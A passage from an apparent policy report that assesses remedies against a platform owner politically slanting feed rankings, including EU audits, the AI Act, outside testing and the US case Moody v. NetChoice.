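| Ranking by stated preferences or cross-party approval | Little, unless a law requires it and outsiders test it |
| Feed without profiling | Some, for people who choose it and if the owner doesn't secretly filter it |
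| EU risk duties, audits and data access | Potentially strong, because outsiders can investigate and impose fines |
| Age limits | Protect only the children they keep out |
| Liability for harmful design | Strong for provable injuries, weak for a political slant |
| Political advertising rules | Little, because they don't cover the ordinary ranking of posts |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Applies to owners too, but only above the threshold of significant harm |
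| Proof of personhood and bot detection | Little, because the owner can make exceptions |
| AI-literacy training | Little against posts that the owner hides |

Outside testing is the most promising of these checks. Commission officials told Martin that they didn't need TikTok's exact algorithm to test its feed, and that they keep their methods secret so platforms can't game them. Similar tests could compare how a platform treats equally popular posts from rival parties. They would be more likely to detect a large, lasting slant than a small one in the last week of a campaign.

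In the United States, the law may protect such a slant. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, but left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. An owner who deliberately promotes a political view could therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one whose algorithm only maximises clicks.

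If regulators gain more control over feeds, a government could use it to favour its supporters. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could enforce badly designed rules selectively against platforms they dislike. Independent courts and published test results would make such abuse harder. So would letting users take their contacts to a competing service or choose a ranking system that neither the platform's owner nor the government controls.
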